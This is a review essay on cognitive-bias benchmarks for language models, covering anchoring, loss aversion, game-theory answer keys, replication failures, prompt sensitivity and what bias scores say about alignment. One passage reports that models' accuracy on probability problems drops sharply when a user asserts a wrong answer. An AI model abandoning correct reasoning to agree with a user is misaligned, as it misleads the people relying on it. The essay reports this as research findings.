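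The weaker models' errors are more familiar. Abe and colleagues report that they mostly fit matching bias, the habit of choosing cards that match the words in the rule even when the rule says "not". On abstract rules, Gemma 3 27B chose the card that could expose a violation in 80 percent of problems when the rule mentioned what was on the card, but in only 5 percent when it didn't.

Oaksford and Chater's account predicts some of the same choices. If the mushroom rule becomes "if people eat this mushroom, they do not get a rash" and the earlier percentages stay the same, the card for someone with a rash is worth 0.05 bits and the card for someone without one is worth about 0.001. The card that matches the word "rash" is again the better choice, so a model that only looks for words from the rule could turn over the same cards as one that weighs evidence carefully.

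## When is it a mistake to use an anchor, refuse a gamble or cooperate?

Clearer wording can settle the right answer to a card or taxicab problem. With anchors, bets and games, the right answer also depends on facts about the situation that benchmark items often leave out, such as where a number came from or how much money somebody has.

### Where the number came from

Anchoring replicated better than almost any other effect in the large replication studies, so the dispute is more about when it is a mistake to let a number sway an estimate than about whether people do. In the classic experiment, people watched a wheel land on a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The wheel had no connection with the United Nations, so the number should not have affected their estimates, but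 it did.

In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, Thorstad contrasts this with a study in which changing the listing price of a house changed what people would pay for it. Better houses usually have higher listing prices, so a buyer who ignored the price would be ignoring evidence of the house's value. On this view, anchoring is a bias only when a number has more influence than its relevance justifies.

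Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, put this distinction into a test by giving models identical numbers with different origins. The test used 50 factual questions with numerical answers. The high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5. In one version, Jhang described the number as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. In the other, it came from a "reliable reference source". The measure is

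anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)].

If the true answer is 200, the anchors are 300 and 133. A model that answers 220 after seeing 300 and 180 after seeing 133 has an index of 0.25. A model that ignores the anchors scores 0, and one that repeats them scores 1.

If a model averages the anchor with its own guess on this logarithmic scale, the index equals the weight on the anchor. The right weight for a random number is 0. For a reliable source, it ranges from close to 1 when the model has no other information about the answer to 0 when the model's own guess is certain.

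Random numbers had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But Qwen3-8B, a small model that Jhang ran without step-by-step reasoning, had an index of about 0.95, so it almost repeated numbers it had been told were random, which is an error on any view. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen's index fell to 0.34 but gpt-oss-120b's rose from 0.04 to 0.20, so asking for several estimates does not reduce anchoring in every model.

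The models did not all respond to the change of source in the same way. Jhang points out that a model may be right to ignore the "reliable" source, since that source is always wrong by a factor of 1.5 and the model may know the answer. Three of the six set-ups did so well on this check in trial runs that Jhang dropped their formal anchoring tests. The most informative questions would be ones on which a model has only partial knowledge. Bose has not yet tested such questions either, but found that gpt-oss-120B ignored anchors on known facts and nearly repeated them on invented quantities.

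Jhang made a similar comparison with defaults, asking how likely it was that one of two everyday options was better for somebody. Calling an option the current choice or the default, while noting that this had been decided by chance, generally changed the answer little. A recommendation from an adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances changed it a lot. A good reasoner would respond this way, because only the recommendation was evidence about which option was better for the person.

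Other evidence of error comes from much weaker models. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, by calculating the probability each model assigned to every answer from 0 to 100 percent. The control question used a roulette wheel that landed on 10 or 65. Across the questions, the average answer was mostly higher when the models saw the higher number. Where a wheel lands is no reason to change an answer, but a model as simple as GPT-2 may just be repeating a number it has recently seen.

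Longer reasoning does not seem to reduce anchoring. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models and found no reduction. Anchoring was also the only type of bias in the test that went in the same direction as in humans overall. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring slightly on all five anchoring items, but five items are too few to establish the effect.

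Benchmark items often omit the anchor's source. A manager who is asked about 87 percent of a budget, as in Malberg and colleagues' marketing item, may reasonably suppose that somebody has proposed a similar figure. If the item described the number as randomly generated, as Jhang's items do, shifting an answer towards it would clearly be a mistake.

### Anchors in computer code

Thorstad applies the same standard to a 2022 study by Erik Jones and Jacob Steinhardt, who looked for anchoring in two models that write code, OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen. They used 164 programming problems, each with the first line of a function, an English description of what it should do, and examples of correct inputs and outputs.

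Before each problem, Jones and Steinhardt inserted a faulty version of the same function. It began with up to eight lines of a correct solution and continued with tempting but wrong lines, such as code that prints values instead of returning them. The real problem came next, followed by the same correct opening lines, and the model had to write the rest. Anchoring here means finishing the function in the same wrong way as the faulty version.

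Thorstad counts this among the cases where the charge of bias is weaker than it appears, because relying on an anchor is a mistake only if the model misuses the information in it. Earlier code in a file is usually informative because it shows what the programmer is trying to do. Passages that start with the same lines also often continue in the same way, so a model that predicts text has good reason to expect the repetition.

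However, the model also had the description and the examples, which are much better evidence of what the programmer wanted. If the examples show a function returning a value, a version that only prints it is wrong, even if such repetition is common in real files. Copying the faulty lines looks like giving an anchor too much weight, although some weight was reasonable. The error would be clearer if the first function were labelled as a failed attempt in the prompt.

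### A bet that some people should refuse

Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tests for it and eight other biases. Its answer key counts a response as biased if it refuses a gamble with a positive expected value because of the possible loss.

Consider an even bet to win $110 or lose $100. Its expected value is 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 100, or $5, so by this key one should take it. But expected utility theory, the usual norm for such choices, averages how much each outcome is worth to the person, which need not be proportional to the money. A common assumption is logarithmic utility, on which doubling your wealth is worth the same whether you start rich or poor. Someone with wealth w should then accept only if

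0.5 × ln(w + 110) + 0.5 × ln(w − 100) > ln(w),

which is the same as (w + 110) × (w − 100) > w².

| Wealth | Left side | Right side | Value of the bet to this person | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1,110 × 900 = 999,000 | 1,000,000 | −$0.50 | Refuse |
| $10,000 | 10,110 × 9,900 = 100,089,000 | 100,000,000 | +$4.45 | Accept |

The right choice changes when the person's wealth reaches $1,100. A benchmark question that describes the bet but not the person's wealth therefore has no single right answer under expected utility theory, and a model that advises refusing the bet may be giving good advice to someone poor.

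The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this defence is limited. If someone would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, the next $110 is never worth more to them than the last $100. If each extra dollar is also worth less than the one before, the value of an extra dollar must fall by at least an eleventh each time they become $210 richer. After 50 such steps, or $10,500, an extra dollar would be worth less than 1 percent of its original value. Rabin proved that such a person would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large, which is absurd.

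Most people in rich countries are worth far more than $1,100, especially counting their future earnings, yet many refuse small bets like this. Diminishing returns to wealth cannot plausibly explain these refusals, and loss aversion is the usual alternative explanation. Rabin's argument therefore supports the benchmark's answer key when the stakes are small compared with what the person has, but not when the loss would be serious.

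A question in Rationality Check! does better, separating loss aversion from ordinary caution about wealth fairly well. Zhou and colleagues offer a gamble with an even chance of winning $80 or losing $50, and refusing it means no gain or loss. Someone with logarithmic utility and more than about $133 should accept. Someone who gives losses twice the weight of gains should refuse, because 80 is less than 2 × 50. But a model that avoided every risk would fail this question and still do well on the same benchmark's risk questionnaires.

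Psychologists also dispute how general loss aversion is. A 2024 meta-analysis led by Alexander Brown pooled 607 estimates and found that people weight losses about twice as heavily as gains on average. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that losses do not generally have more impact than gains, and that much of the evidence cited for loss aversion has other explanations, such as a preference for keeping things as they are. Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart found in 2015 that loss aversion depends on the other bets in the experiment. It disappeared when the possible gains and losses covered the same range, and reversed when the losses covered a wider range than the gains.

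This second dispute affects any claim that a model is as loss averse as people, because people's measured loss aversion may depend on which bets the researchers used. It doesn't affect the answer key, because if refusing the $80 bet is a mistake, it is still a mistake even if most people would accept the bet.

### What the conversation benchmark measures

Weerasekara and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a biased message from a user makes a model more biased. They gave eight models scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' dataset after no message, a neutral message or a biased one. Biased messages raised the average score in six models, by 0.02 to 0.05. Most of the increase came from having any message at all. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.35 with no message, 0.44 after a neutral one and 0.40 after a biased one. Messages that expressed the same bias as the test had no special effect.

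These scores measure the size of a shift but not its direction. Erratic answers also raise them, as Malberg and colleagues' random program showed. A rise from 0.35 to 0.44 could therefore mean the model became more erratic rather than more biased.

The paper is also unclear about how much the answer key matters, because it describes two ways of scoring. One is Malberg and colleagues' formula, which compares a model's answers to two versions of a scenario. The other gives 1 for the biased option, 0.5 for an ambiguous one and 0 for the unbiased one. A model that refused the gamble in both versions would normally show no shift under the formula but maximum bias under the second method. Another problem is that in some of the loss-aversion scenarios borrowed from Malberg and colleagues, the sure gain is worth more than the gamble on average, so refusing is right even for someone who cares only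 about expected value.

### Mugs and money already spent

Loss aversion is also the standard explanation of the endowment effect, in which people value an object more once they own it. Zhou and colleagues measure this effect by subtracting the most a model would pay for a mug from the least it would accept to sell one, and they treat a larger gap as less rational.

Researchers dispute what the gap between selling and buying prices measures. Sellers routinely ask for more than their minimum and buyers offer less than their maximum, because they expect to bargain. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported in 2005 that the gap disappeared when they trained participants in the pricing procedure and let them practise. A benchmark item should therefore make clear that the stated price cannot influence the deal. Otherwise, a model may show a gap because it has sensibly learned how people haggle.

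Sunk-cost items have a similar weakness. As with the concert ticket, past spending can be evidence of value, and abandoning a project can damage a person's reputation for finishing things. The answer key is reliable only if the item rules out these reasons. The sunk-cost items in PsyAgentBench nearly did this by stating that the project had poor prospects.

### Cooperation scored two ways

Rationality Check! counts defection as rational in some games and cooperation in others. Zhou and colleagues give the payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time.

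| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 40 points each | 12 for you, 50 for the other |
| You defect | 50 for you, 12 for the other | 25 points each |

If the players meet once and each cares only about their own points, defecting is better whatever the other player does. It earns 50 points instead of 40 if the other cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if the other defects. This is the textbook answer, and it is hard to dispute under those two conditions. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the share of defections as the rationality score.

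They score a ten-round version in the same way. The argument works backwards. In round ten there are no later rounds to influence, so both players defect. Since nothing in round nine can change that, they defect in round nine too, and so on back to the first round. Constant defection is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing their plan at any point in the game.

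But this assumes each player is sure the other reasons the same way. The other player might instead be a reciprocator, who cooperates until you defect and then defects for the rest of the game.

| Your plan | Points against a reciprocator | Points against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 275 | 250 |
| Cooperate until the other defects, and defect in round ten anyway | 410 | 237 |

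The second plan earns more on average if the chance of facing a reciprocator is at least 9 percent. In the game prompts that Zhou and colleagues print, the opponent is described as human and the goal is to maximise one's own earnings. Many people cooperate in such games, so a model that cooperates early may be pursuing its goal well, but it loses rationality points.

In the infinitely repeated version, cooperation counts as rational. One difference between the games does justify a change, which is that there is no known last round, so the backward argument cannot start. If both players are reciprocators, cooperating earns 40 points a round. Defecting earns 50 once and 25 a round from then on. If δ is the chance that the game continues after each round, cooperation is at least as good when

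40 ≥ 50 × (1 − δ) + 25 × δ,

so when δ is 0.4 or more. This requires that the model doesn't know when the game will end. If it knew that it would play ten rounds, the game would be the finite one under another name.

Constant defection is also an equilibrium when the game has no known end, because a player who expects the other to defect forever has no reason to cooperate. So although cooperation can be rational in such a game, the lack of a known end doesn't make defection irrational.

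Zhou and colleagues give a different reason for the change. They say this part of the benchmark is about whether agents can achieve better results together. This changes the standard from what is best for one player to what is best for both, and nothing in the game requires that. Two players who cooperate in the one-off game also do better, getting 40 points each instead of 25. If the joint result is the standard, cooperation should count as rational there too.

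The stag hunt is different because cooperating is in each player's own interest if the other cooperates too. If both players hunt the stag, they get 10 points each. If only one hunts it, that player gets 1 and the other gets 8 for playing safe. If both play safe, they get 5 each. Hunting the stag has the higher expected score only if the chance that the other player will hunt it is above two-thirds. A model that plays safe may have estimated a lower chance than that, but the benchmark gives it a lower score because the pair earns less.

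The score for these games is

efficiency = (actual payoff − lowest payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff).

If the formula's highest and lowest payoffs are the 50 and 12 that one player can get in a round of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators score 0.74 each and two defectors 0.34 each. A player who always exploited a cooperative partner would score 1, but the pair would average only 0.5. The formula therefore rewards cooperation only if one averages the two players' scores.

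The two standards may explain why most models scored below people in the game theory domain but above them in the games of cooperation and coordination. Zhou and colleagues suggest that strategic games are too complex for most models. A model that usually cooperates would show the same pattern, whether or not the games were too complex for it. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by having the model play against opponents with fixed strategies and counting its points.

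Other games in the same domain have answer keys that are harder to dispute. In the beauty contest, two players each pick a number from 0 to 100, and the one closer to two-thirds of the average wins. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so choosing 0 is never a mistake. In larger groups, 0 is often a mistake because other people seldom pick it. Human results from larger groups would therefore be a poor comparison for the two-player game, even though its answer key is right.

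### Beliefs and preferences

Questions about bets and games concern what somebody should choose (preferences), while most anchoring questions concern what is true (beliefs). In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Pietro Bini and three colleagues compared models' answers to the two kinds of question. They put six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024, and collected 100 answers to each question from every model. They classified each answer as rational, human-like (irrational in the way most people are) or neither.

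Compared with older models, advanced large models answered rationally about 41 percentage points more often on belief questions but 23 points less often on preference questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro was mostly rational on all ten belief questions, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. The table gives the share of rational answers to each preference question from the advanced large model of each of the four developers.

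| Preference question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks to avoid losses but not to make gains | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Loss aversion | 100% | 34% | 12% | 100% |
| Giving small probabilities too much weight | 92% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
| Judging a choice in isolation | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Avoiding unknown probabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
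| Being less patient about the near future than the distant future | 100% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Bini and colleagues suggest that newer models pick up human preferences from training on people's ratings of their answers, while more data and computing power help them find correct answers about beliefs. The researchers did not test either explanation. All 12 models are now old, but later evidence on beliefs is similar. Jhang found that, when asked for a single estimate on base-rate problems, all six set-ups in the 2026 study came close to the answer from Bayes' rule.

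The result for preferences depends more on the answer key. In the first part of the table's first question, the respondent receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. In the second part, the respondent receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both choices are between ending up with a sure $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so choosing the sure option once and the gamble once is inconsistent, at least for anyone with a definite preference. Bini and colleagues count only choosing the sure option both times as rational, but expected utility theory also allows someone who enjoys risk to gamble both times.

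The answer key for unknown probabilities raises a deeper dispute. The question comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1961 described one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 balls in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whether the winning colour is red or black. Under expected utility theory, this implies that they think red and black each have less than a 50 percent chance in the second urn, which is impossible. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that permits these choices, in which a person considers several possible mixes and judges each bet by the worst one. All four models made the same choices as these people every time, so under that rule the zeros in that row would become 100 percent.

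## Would the scores be reliable if the human disputes were settled?

If psychologists agreed on the size of every human effect and on every norm, benchmarks could use the correct answer keys and human figures. A model's score might still change when somebody rephrased the questions or reran them. On this rival view, bias benchmarks are weak mainly because they measure models badly, and the disputes about people are a side issue.

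In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) warns that researchers can mistake statistical patterns for psychological ones, and calls such patterns "measurement phantoms". A reliable test gives similar results when researchers repeat it, when they reword its items without changing the meaning, and when they compare items meant to measure the same thing. Lin argues that many studies give human tests to models without establishing any of this.

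A reliable score is still wrong if the answer key is wrong. In Alsagheer and colleagues' item about 995 farmers and five doctors, a model that answered "doctor" in every run and every wording would have a perfectly stable score, but the test would still mark good reasoning as bias. So unreliability can't be the only problem, though it could still be the larger one.

### Five prompting techniques, repeated

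The best-known warning is *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024), which retested five published claims about how the wording of a prompt changes a model's accuracy. It didn't repeat any human-bias experiments. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 on questions from five reasoning tests, including a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. They picked 150 faultless questions from each test by hand.

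| Change to the prompt | Original claim | Result of the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "Let's think step by step" | Accuracy about 36% higher on average | No change overall |
| Telling the model that it is an expert | Much better answers | 1% higher, not significant |
| Describing the user as very educated or very uneducated | Worse answers for the uneducated user | No significant difference |
| Adding an emotional appeal, such as "This is very important to my career" | Up to 115% better | 1% higher, not significant |
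| Stating the question twice | 2.5 to 2.9% higher | Significantly better for the two Llama 3 models only |

The emotional appeal had looked doubtful even before the repeat. Vaugrante and colleagues recalculated the average gain from the original study's numbers and got 4.4 percent on the tasks behind the headline figure. The headline figure was higher because the original researchers had reported the most successful of their 11 appeals.

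With 150 questions, a comparison of prompts for one model on one test can easily miss a real difference. Step-by-step prompting raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy on one test by 8.7 percentage points, but the gain was not statistically significant. Together, though, the six models gave 4,500 answers to each kind of prompt, enough to detect an overall difference of about 2 points, so gains as large as those in the original papers should have been visible.

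It is less clear what the failures mean. When psychologists repeat an experiment on new people, the new people are much like the old ones. Here the models had changed, and newer ones often reason step by step without being asked. The original claims may have been wrong, or they may have been right about models that nobody uses any more. Bias scores have the same problem because a published score describes one version of a model and may be a poor guide to its successor.

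### How much does the wording matter?

Lin's review cites studies in which trivial format changes, such as extra spaces or different punctuation, moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg examine earlier findings about models' moral preferences. According to Lin, many of those preferences reversed when the researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

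In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) also found that the order and labels of the options affected the answers of GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Telling the models that the order and labels were random did not help.

A paired test removes some of this. If the label "(A)" raises a model's answers to both versions of a question by one point, the difference between them stays the same. Pairing doesn't help when the label affects one version more than the other.

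Researchers also have to separate the effect of wording from randomness, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. *BiAxisBias* (2026), a study of social prejudice in eight models, measured both. Answers differed 7.0 percent of the time between two wordings with the same meaning and 4.2 percent of the time between two identical prompts. So more than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording would have appeared without any rewording. The rest is probably a real effect of wording, although it is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for differences among the eight models.

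The setting in which a model is deployed can matter more than wording. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared how paraphrasing and deployment setting affect models' preferences. Paraphrasing made a significant difference in 10 percent of comparisons and the setting in 37 percent. Every scenario in the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues is about management, so its scores might not apply to a model that gives medical advice, even if paraphrasing didn't change them.

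Results also vary with the language of the test. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same tasks in English, Hebrew and Russian. On Wason's card problem, only ChatGPT showed anything like confirmation bias, and only in Russian. The models' estimates of word frequencies also differed by language, but that is harder to interpret because how often a letter starts a word actually differs between languages.

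Some effects survive rewording. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found a gain–loss framing effect in all seven models it tested. To check whether the templates had caused the effect, the researchers rewrote 32 scenarios by hand in a conversational style, and two of the researchers confirmed that the facts and numbers had not changed. They ran each version three times on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare the effect of the frame with ordinary variation between runs. The framing effect persisted. One paraphrase per scenario is a modest test, but the result makes it hard to dismiss the effect as an accident of phrasing.

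### Longer reasoning and a suspicious reversal

If a bias comes from a hasty first answer, more reasoning should reduce it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested this in October 2026 with 30 items from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases. It used seven models from four developers and matched each reasoning model to a version that answers directly. The reasoning models could use up to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens to reason. The paper ran every version of every item ten times.

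Reasoning did not make the shifts smaller. Their average size was 0.03 higher in the reasoning models than in their partners, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.07, so there may be no difference. The shifts also did not reliably shrink in any model as it reasoned more.

However, the limits often failed to control how much the models reasoned. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit, while DeepSeek-R1 went over the lowest limit in 79 percent of its calls. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model whose reasoning grew noticeably with the limit, and it averaged just 620 tokens at the highest limit. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of much longer reasoning.

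Earlier studies of anchoring disagree about this too. Jhang cites two that found less anchoring in reasoning models, one of them in price negotiations. In a third study he cites, stronger GPT models still anchored when told to ignore the number.

The directions of the shifts are the strangest part of the October study. A positive score is supposed to mean that a model shifted in the same direction as people do.

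| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | +0.11 to +0.22 |
| Availability | −0.04 | −0.07 to +0.01 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.07 | −0.12 to −0.03 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.04 |
| Framing | −0.34 | −0.40 to −0.25 |
| Loss aversion | −0.59 | −0.91 to +0.03 |

Malberg and colleagues found that the vast majority of their scores were positive, with an average of 0.41 for framing. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* suggests that its results might differ from theirs because it tested newer models, used a small sample of items or averaged over ten answers. It also suggests that training may have pushed models past neutral.

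The formulas suggest a more mundane explanation. Malberg and colleagues usually subtract the treatment answer from the control answer and multiply by k, the number that sets the direction. The October study subtracts the control answer from the treatment answer, and says it applies the benchmark's k "as specified". Unless somebody also reversed k, scores of this type will have the wrong sign.

If a model rates a supplier 5 when told that 90 percent of its orders are on time and 3 when told that 10 percent are late, the original score with k at 1 is +0.40. The new formula divides by the length of the seven-point scale and gives (3 − 5) / 6, or −0.33. An ordinary framing effect would look like a reversed one, about the size shown in the table.

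This error may not affect anchoring, because the original formula can measure each answer's distance from a reference point. If that point is an anchor higher than both answers, subtracting the treatment's distance from the control's gives the treatment answer minus the control answer, which is the order the October study uses.

This is an inference from the printed formulas, and the study's released data could settle it by showing whether ratings went down when the description was negative. The finding about reasoning would hold either way, since the size of a shift doesn't depend on its sign. But that check is needed before claiming that models have the opposite of a human bias, and no new research on people could replace it.

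### The classic problems in disguise

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) repeated classic cognitive tests on the latest commercial models and report, in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, that the errors found in earlier studies no longer appeared. They give no figures for this, but their main experiment supports it. They tested models from eight developers, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models did almost perfectly on most famous probability paradoxes, but accuracy fell by more than 20 percent on average when the researchers told the same problems as different stories.

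One of the disguised problems is based on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, one of three doors hides a car and the other two hide goats. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant wins the car two times out of three by switching. In the new version, the doors hide two sheep and a car, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, whose billionaire owner will pay to get it back. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens, at random, one of the other doors that hides a sheep, and reveals the ordinary one.

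| Behind the contestant's door | Chance beforehand | Chance that the host then shows the ordinary sheep | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| The billionaire's sheep | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| The car | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| The ordinary sheep | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

The chance that the contestant already has the right sheep is 1/3 divided by (1/3 + 1/6), or two-thirds, so the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch", which is the well-known answer to the standard Monty Hall problem.

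Solving a problem in its original wording is therefore weak evidence that a model can do the reasoning. The size of the drop is less certain, because a disguised problem may be harder to follow as well as less familiar, and the stronger models sometimes recognised the original anyway. The full set of counterintuitive problems has only 20 items. Models averaged 59 percent accuracy on it and the best reached 84 percent, compared with an average of 96 percent on ordinary textbook exercises.

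Avena and colleagues also added a wrong answer to each prompt as the user's opinion. Accuracy fell by 11 percent when the wrong answer stood alone, by 7 percent when it came with an invented justification, and by 34 percent when the justification was a mistaken solution that another model had written. A model can therefore look rational on a benchmark that states only the problem and do much worse with a user who already believes a wrong answer.

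Evidence on later models is limited. Jhang's study from November 2026 included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it covered only a few kinds of judgment. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the October rerun were GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. None of these studies ran a complete bias benchmark on a model from the second half of 2026, so the scores in the main benchmarks come largely from older systems.

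### When a human test misjudges a model

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that researchers can also be unfair to models. They start by distinguishing performance, meaning how well a system does on a task, from competence, meaning what it could do under ideal conditions. For example, a student who knows the material may fail an exam out of nerves. Researchers readily accept that a model can pass a test without being competent, but they seldom consider that a competent model might fail.

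One reason for such a failure is that the test requires a skill besides the one it is meant to measure. In a study by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank, models often did worse when asked which of two sentences was better English than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Answering a question about grammar is a separate skill from following its rules. Another reason is that some problems take more steps than a model can complete before it has to produce its first word. The model may solve these only if it can write out its reasoning.

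Comparing models with people is also difficult because the two may be tested under different conditions. In one study, people outdid models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. In *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models* (2026), Schedl, Hertwig and colleagues raise the related concern that tests of models often borrow one particular kind of psychological experiment, and that the choice of experiment affects how people perform.

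A second mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to decide that a model lacks an ability because it gets the right answers in a different way from people. For example, a model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no human uses that method.

One reply is that an objective answer key avoids the problem. The lily pads covered half the lake on day 47, and that answer is correct however someone reached it. Avena and colleagues chose probability problems partly because mathematicians can prove the answers. The reply works well against mechanistic chauvinism, since scoring only the answers can't penalise an unfamiliar method.

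Settling the human disputes would not remove the extra demands of a test. In the October rerun, one of the Qwen models gave a quantity, such as a percentage, instead of an option number in 7.2 percent of its responses, mostly on anchoring items. The study excluded those answers, but a stricter scoring program would have marked them wrong, and the model would have lost points for using the wrong format. An answer key can show that a model answered wrongly under certain conditions, but a researcher would have to vary those conditions to conclude that the model can't reason about probability.

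The first of these claims may be enough for someone deciding whether to use the model. If people will ask it for quick answers without any reasoning, it matters little that it would have done better with more room to reason. Millière and Rathkopf's argument is strongest against general statements about what models can't do.

### Tests that need fewer disputed findings

Researchers could design benchmarks that depend less on human research, and several methods are already in use. Each of them leaves some problem unsolved.

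The simplest remedy is to state the missing facts in the item, as Jhang does by saying whether an anchor came from a random-number generator. This fixes answer keys that fail because the reader has to guess something, but stating every relevant fact is difficult. Even the sheep problem, which is unusually careful, doesn't specify that the host would have opened a door whatever the contestant picked. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the car, hoping to tempt them away from it, switching is the right answer. Stating more facts can also alert the model to the trap, and the item then no longer tests whether the model would have noticed it unprompted.

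Testing a model for consistency doesn't require a correct answer or a human score to compare against. The researcher asks the same question in several ways and checks whether the answers agree. The test should also repeat identical prompts, as *BiAxisBias* did, because otherwise the researcher may mistake randomness for inconsistency. But a model that is wrong in the same way every time will still pass. The researcher also has to decide which wordings ask the same question, and the dispute over framing is largely about how to decide this.

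Another approach starts from axioms, the basic rules from which decision theorists derive expected utility theory. One of them, transitivity, requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Somebody who instead preferred C to A might pay a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and another to swap B for A, and end up with A again and three dollars less. That would be a bad idea whatever experiments on people found. STEER, a benchmark that Narun Raman and colleagues published in 2024, takes this approach. It divides economic rationality into many small elements, tests them separately, and lets users decide how much each counts towards the overall grade.

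A benchmark based on axioms of rational choice inherits disputes among decision theorists, though not failed replications. Few decision theorists reject transitivity, but many more doubt the axiom that Ellsberg's urns call into question, so including that axiom in a benchmark means taking a side. The axioms also don't measure whether a preference is good, so a model with terrible but consistent priorities could get full marks.

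Where experts disagree about the correct answer, a researcher can score the same responses under each rival answer key. For example, these are the averages for the six preference questions in *Behavioral Economics of AI* when Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is applied to the question about unknown probabilities and the other five keys are left unchanged.

| Model | Rational answers, original key | Rational answers, rival key |
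|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.8% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 39.2% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.0% | 18.7% |

The dispute matters a great deal for judging how rational Gemini 1.5 Pro is, but it doesn't affect the ranking of the four models, because every score goes up by the same amount. Rescoring takes almost no work if the researchers have kept the answers, but it can't fix an ambiguous item, because the answers don't show how the model interpreted the question. Researchers should also choose the rival answer keys in advance, because with enough keys, almost any answer counts as rational under at least one of them.

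Finally, benchmarks can report each effect separately. Bose argues for this because the effects in PsyAgentBench responded so differently to names and personalities that an average would describe none of them. Separate scores also limit the damage from a bad answer key, because readers can ignore a disputed effect and keep the others. The six scores in the October study average −0.17, which hides that anchoring went the other way.

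Separate scores need many more items, though. With five items per bias, that study's interval for its largest effect, loss aversion, included both zero and values close to −0.9. Fifty items that varied as much as the first five would make that interval about a third as wide.

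## Do bias scores support claims about alignment?

A test can be reliable and have a correct answer key without showing whether a model is aligned, because researchers use "aligned" in two ways. It can mean that the model answers as people do, or that it acts as people want it to, or as they should want it to.

### Like people, or good for them?

The two senses can conflict, as in the vaccine problem mentioned earlier, where about 45 percent of people refuse the vaccine. Suppose the vaccine is safer than the disease and a model also refuses it 45 percent of the time. A health agency that uses the model to predict the public's response should leave it unchanged, but parents who ask it for advice need a model that recommends the vaccine. Training that lowered the refusal rate to 5 percent would improve the advice but make the model underestimate public refusal by 40 percentage points.

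A claim that a model is aligned can mean that it behaves like humans or that it meets a norm for good reasoning. A failed replication of a human bias finding can undermine the first kind of claim, while the second depends on having the right norm.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) had models play standard economic games. GPT-4o cooperated more than people do, while the reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximising its own payoff. GPT-4o therefore imitated people poorly, but many users might want an assistant that cooperates more than they do.

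### Irrational or misaligned?

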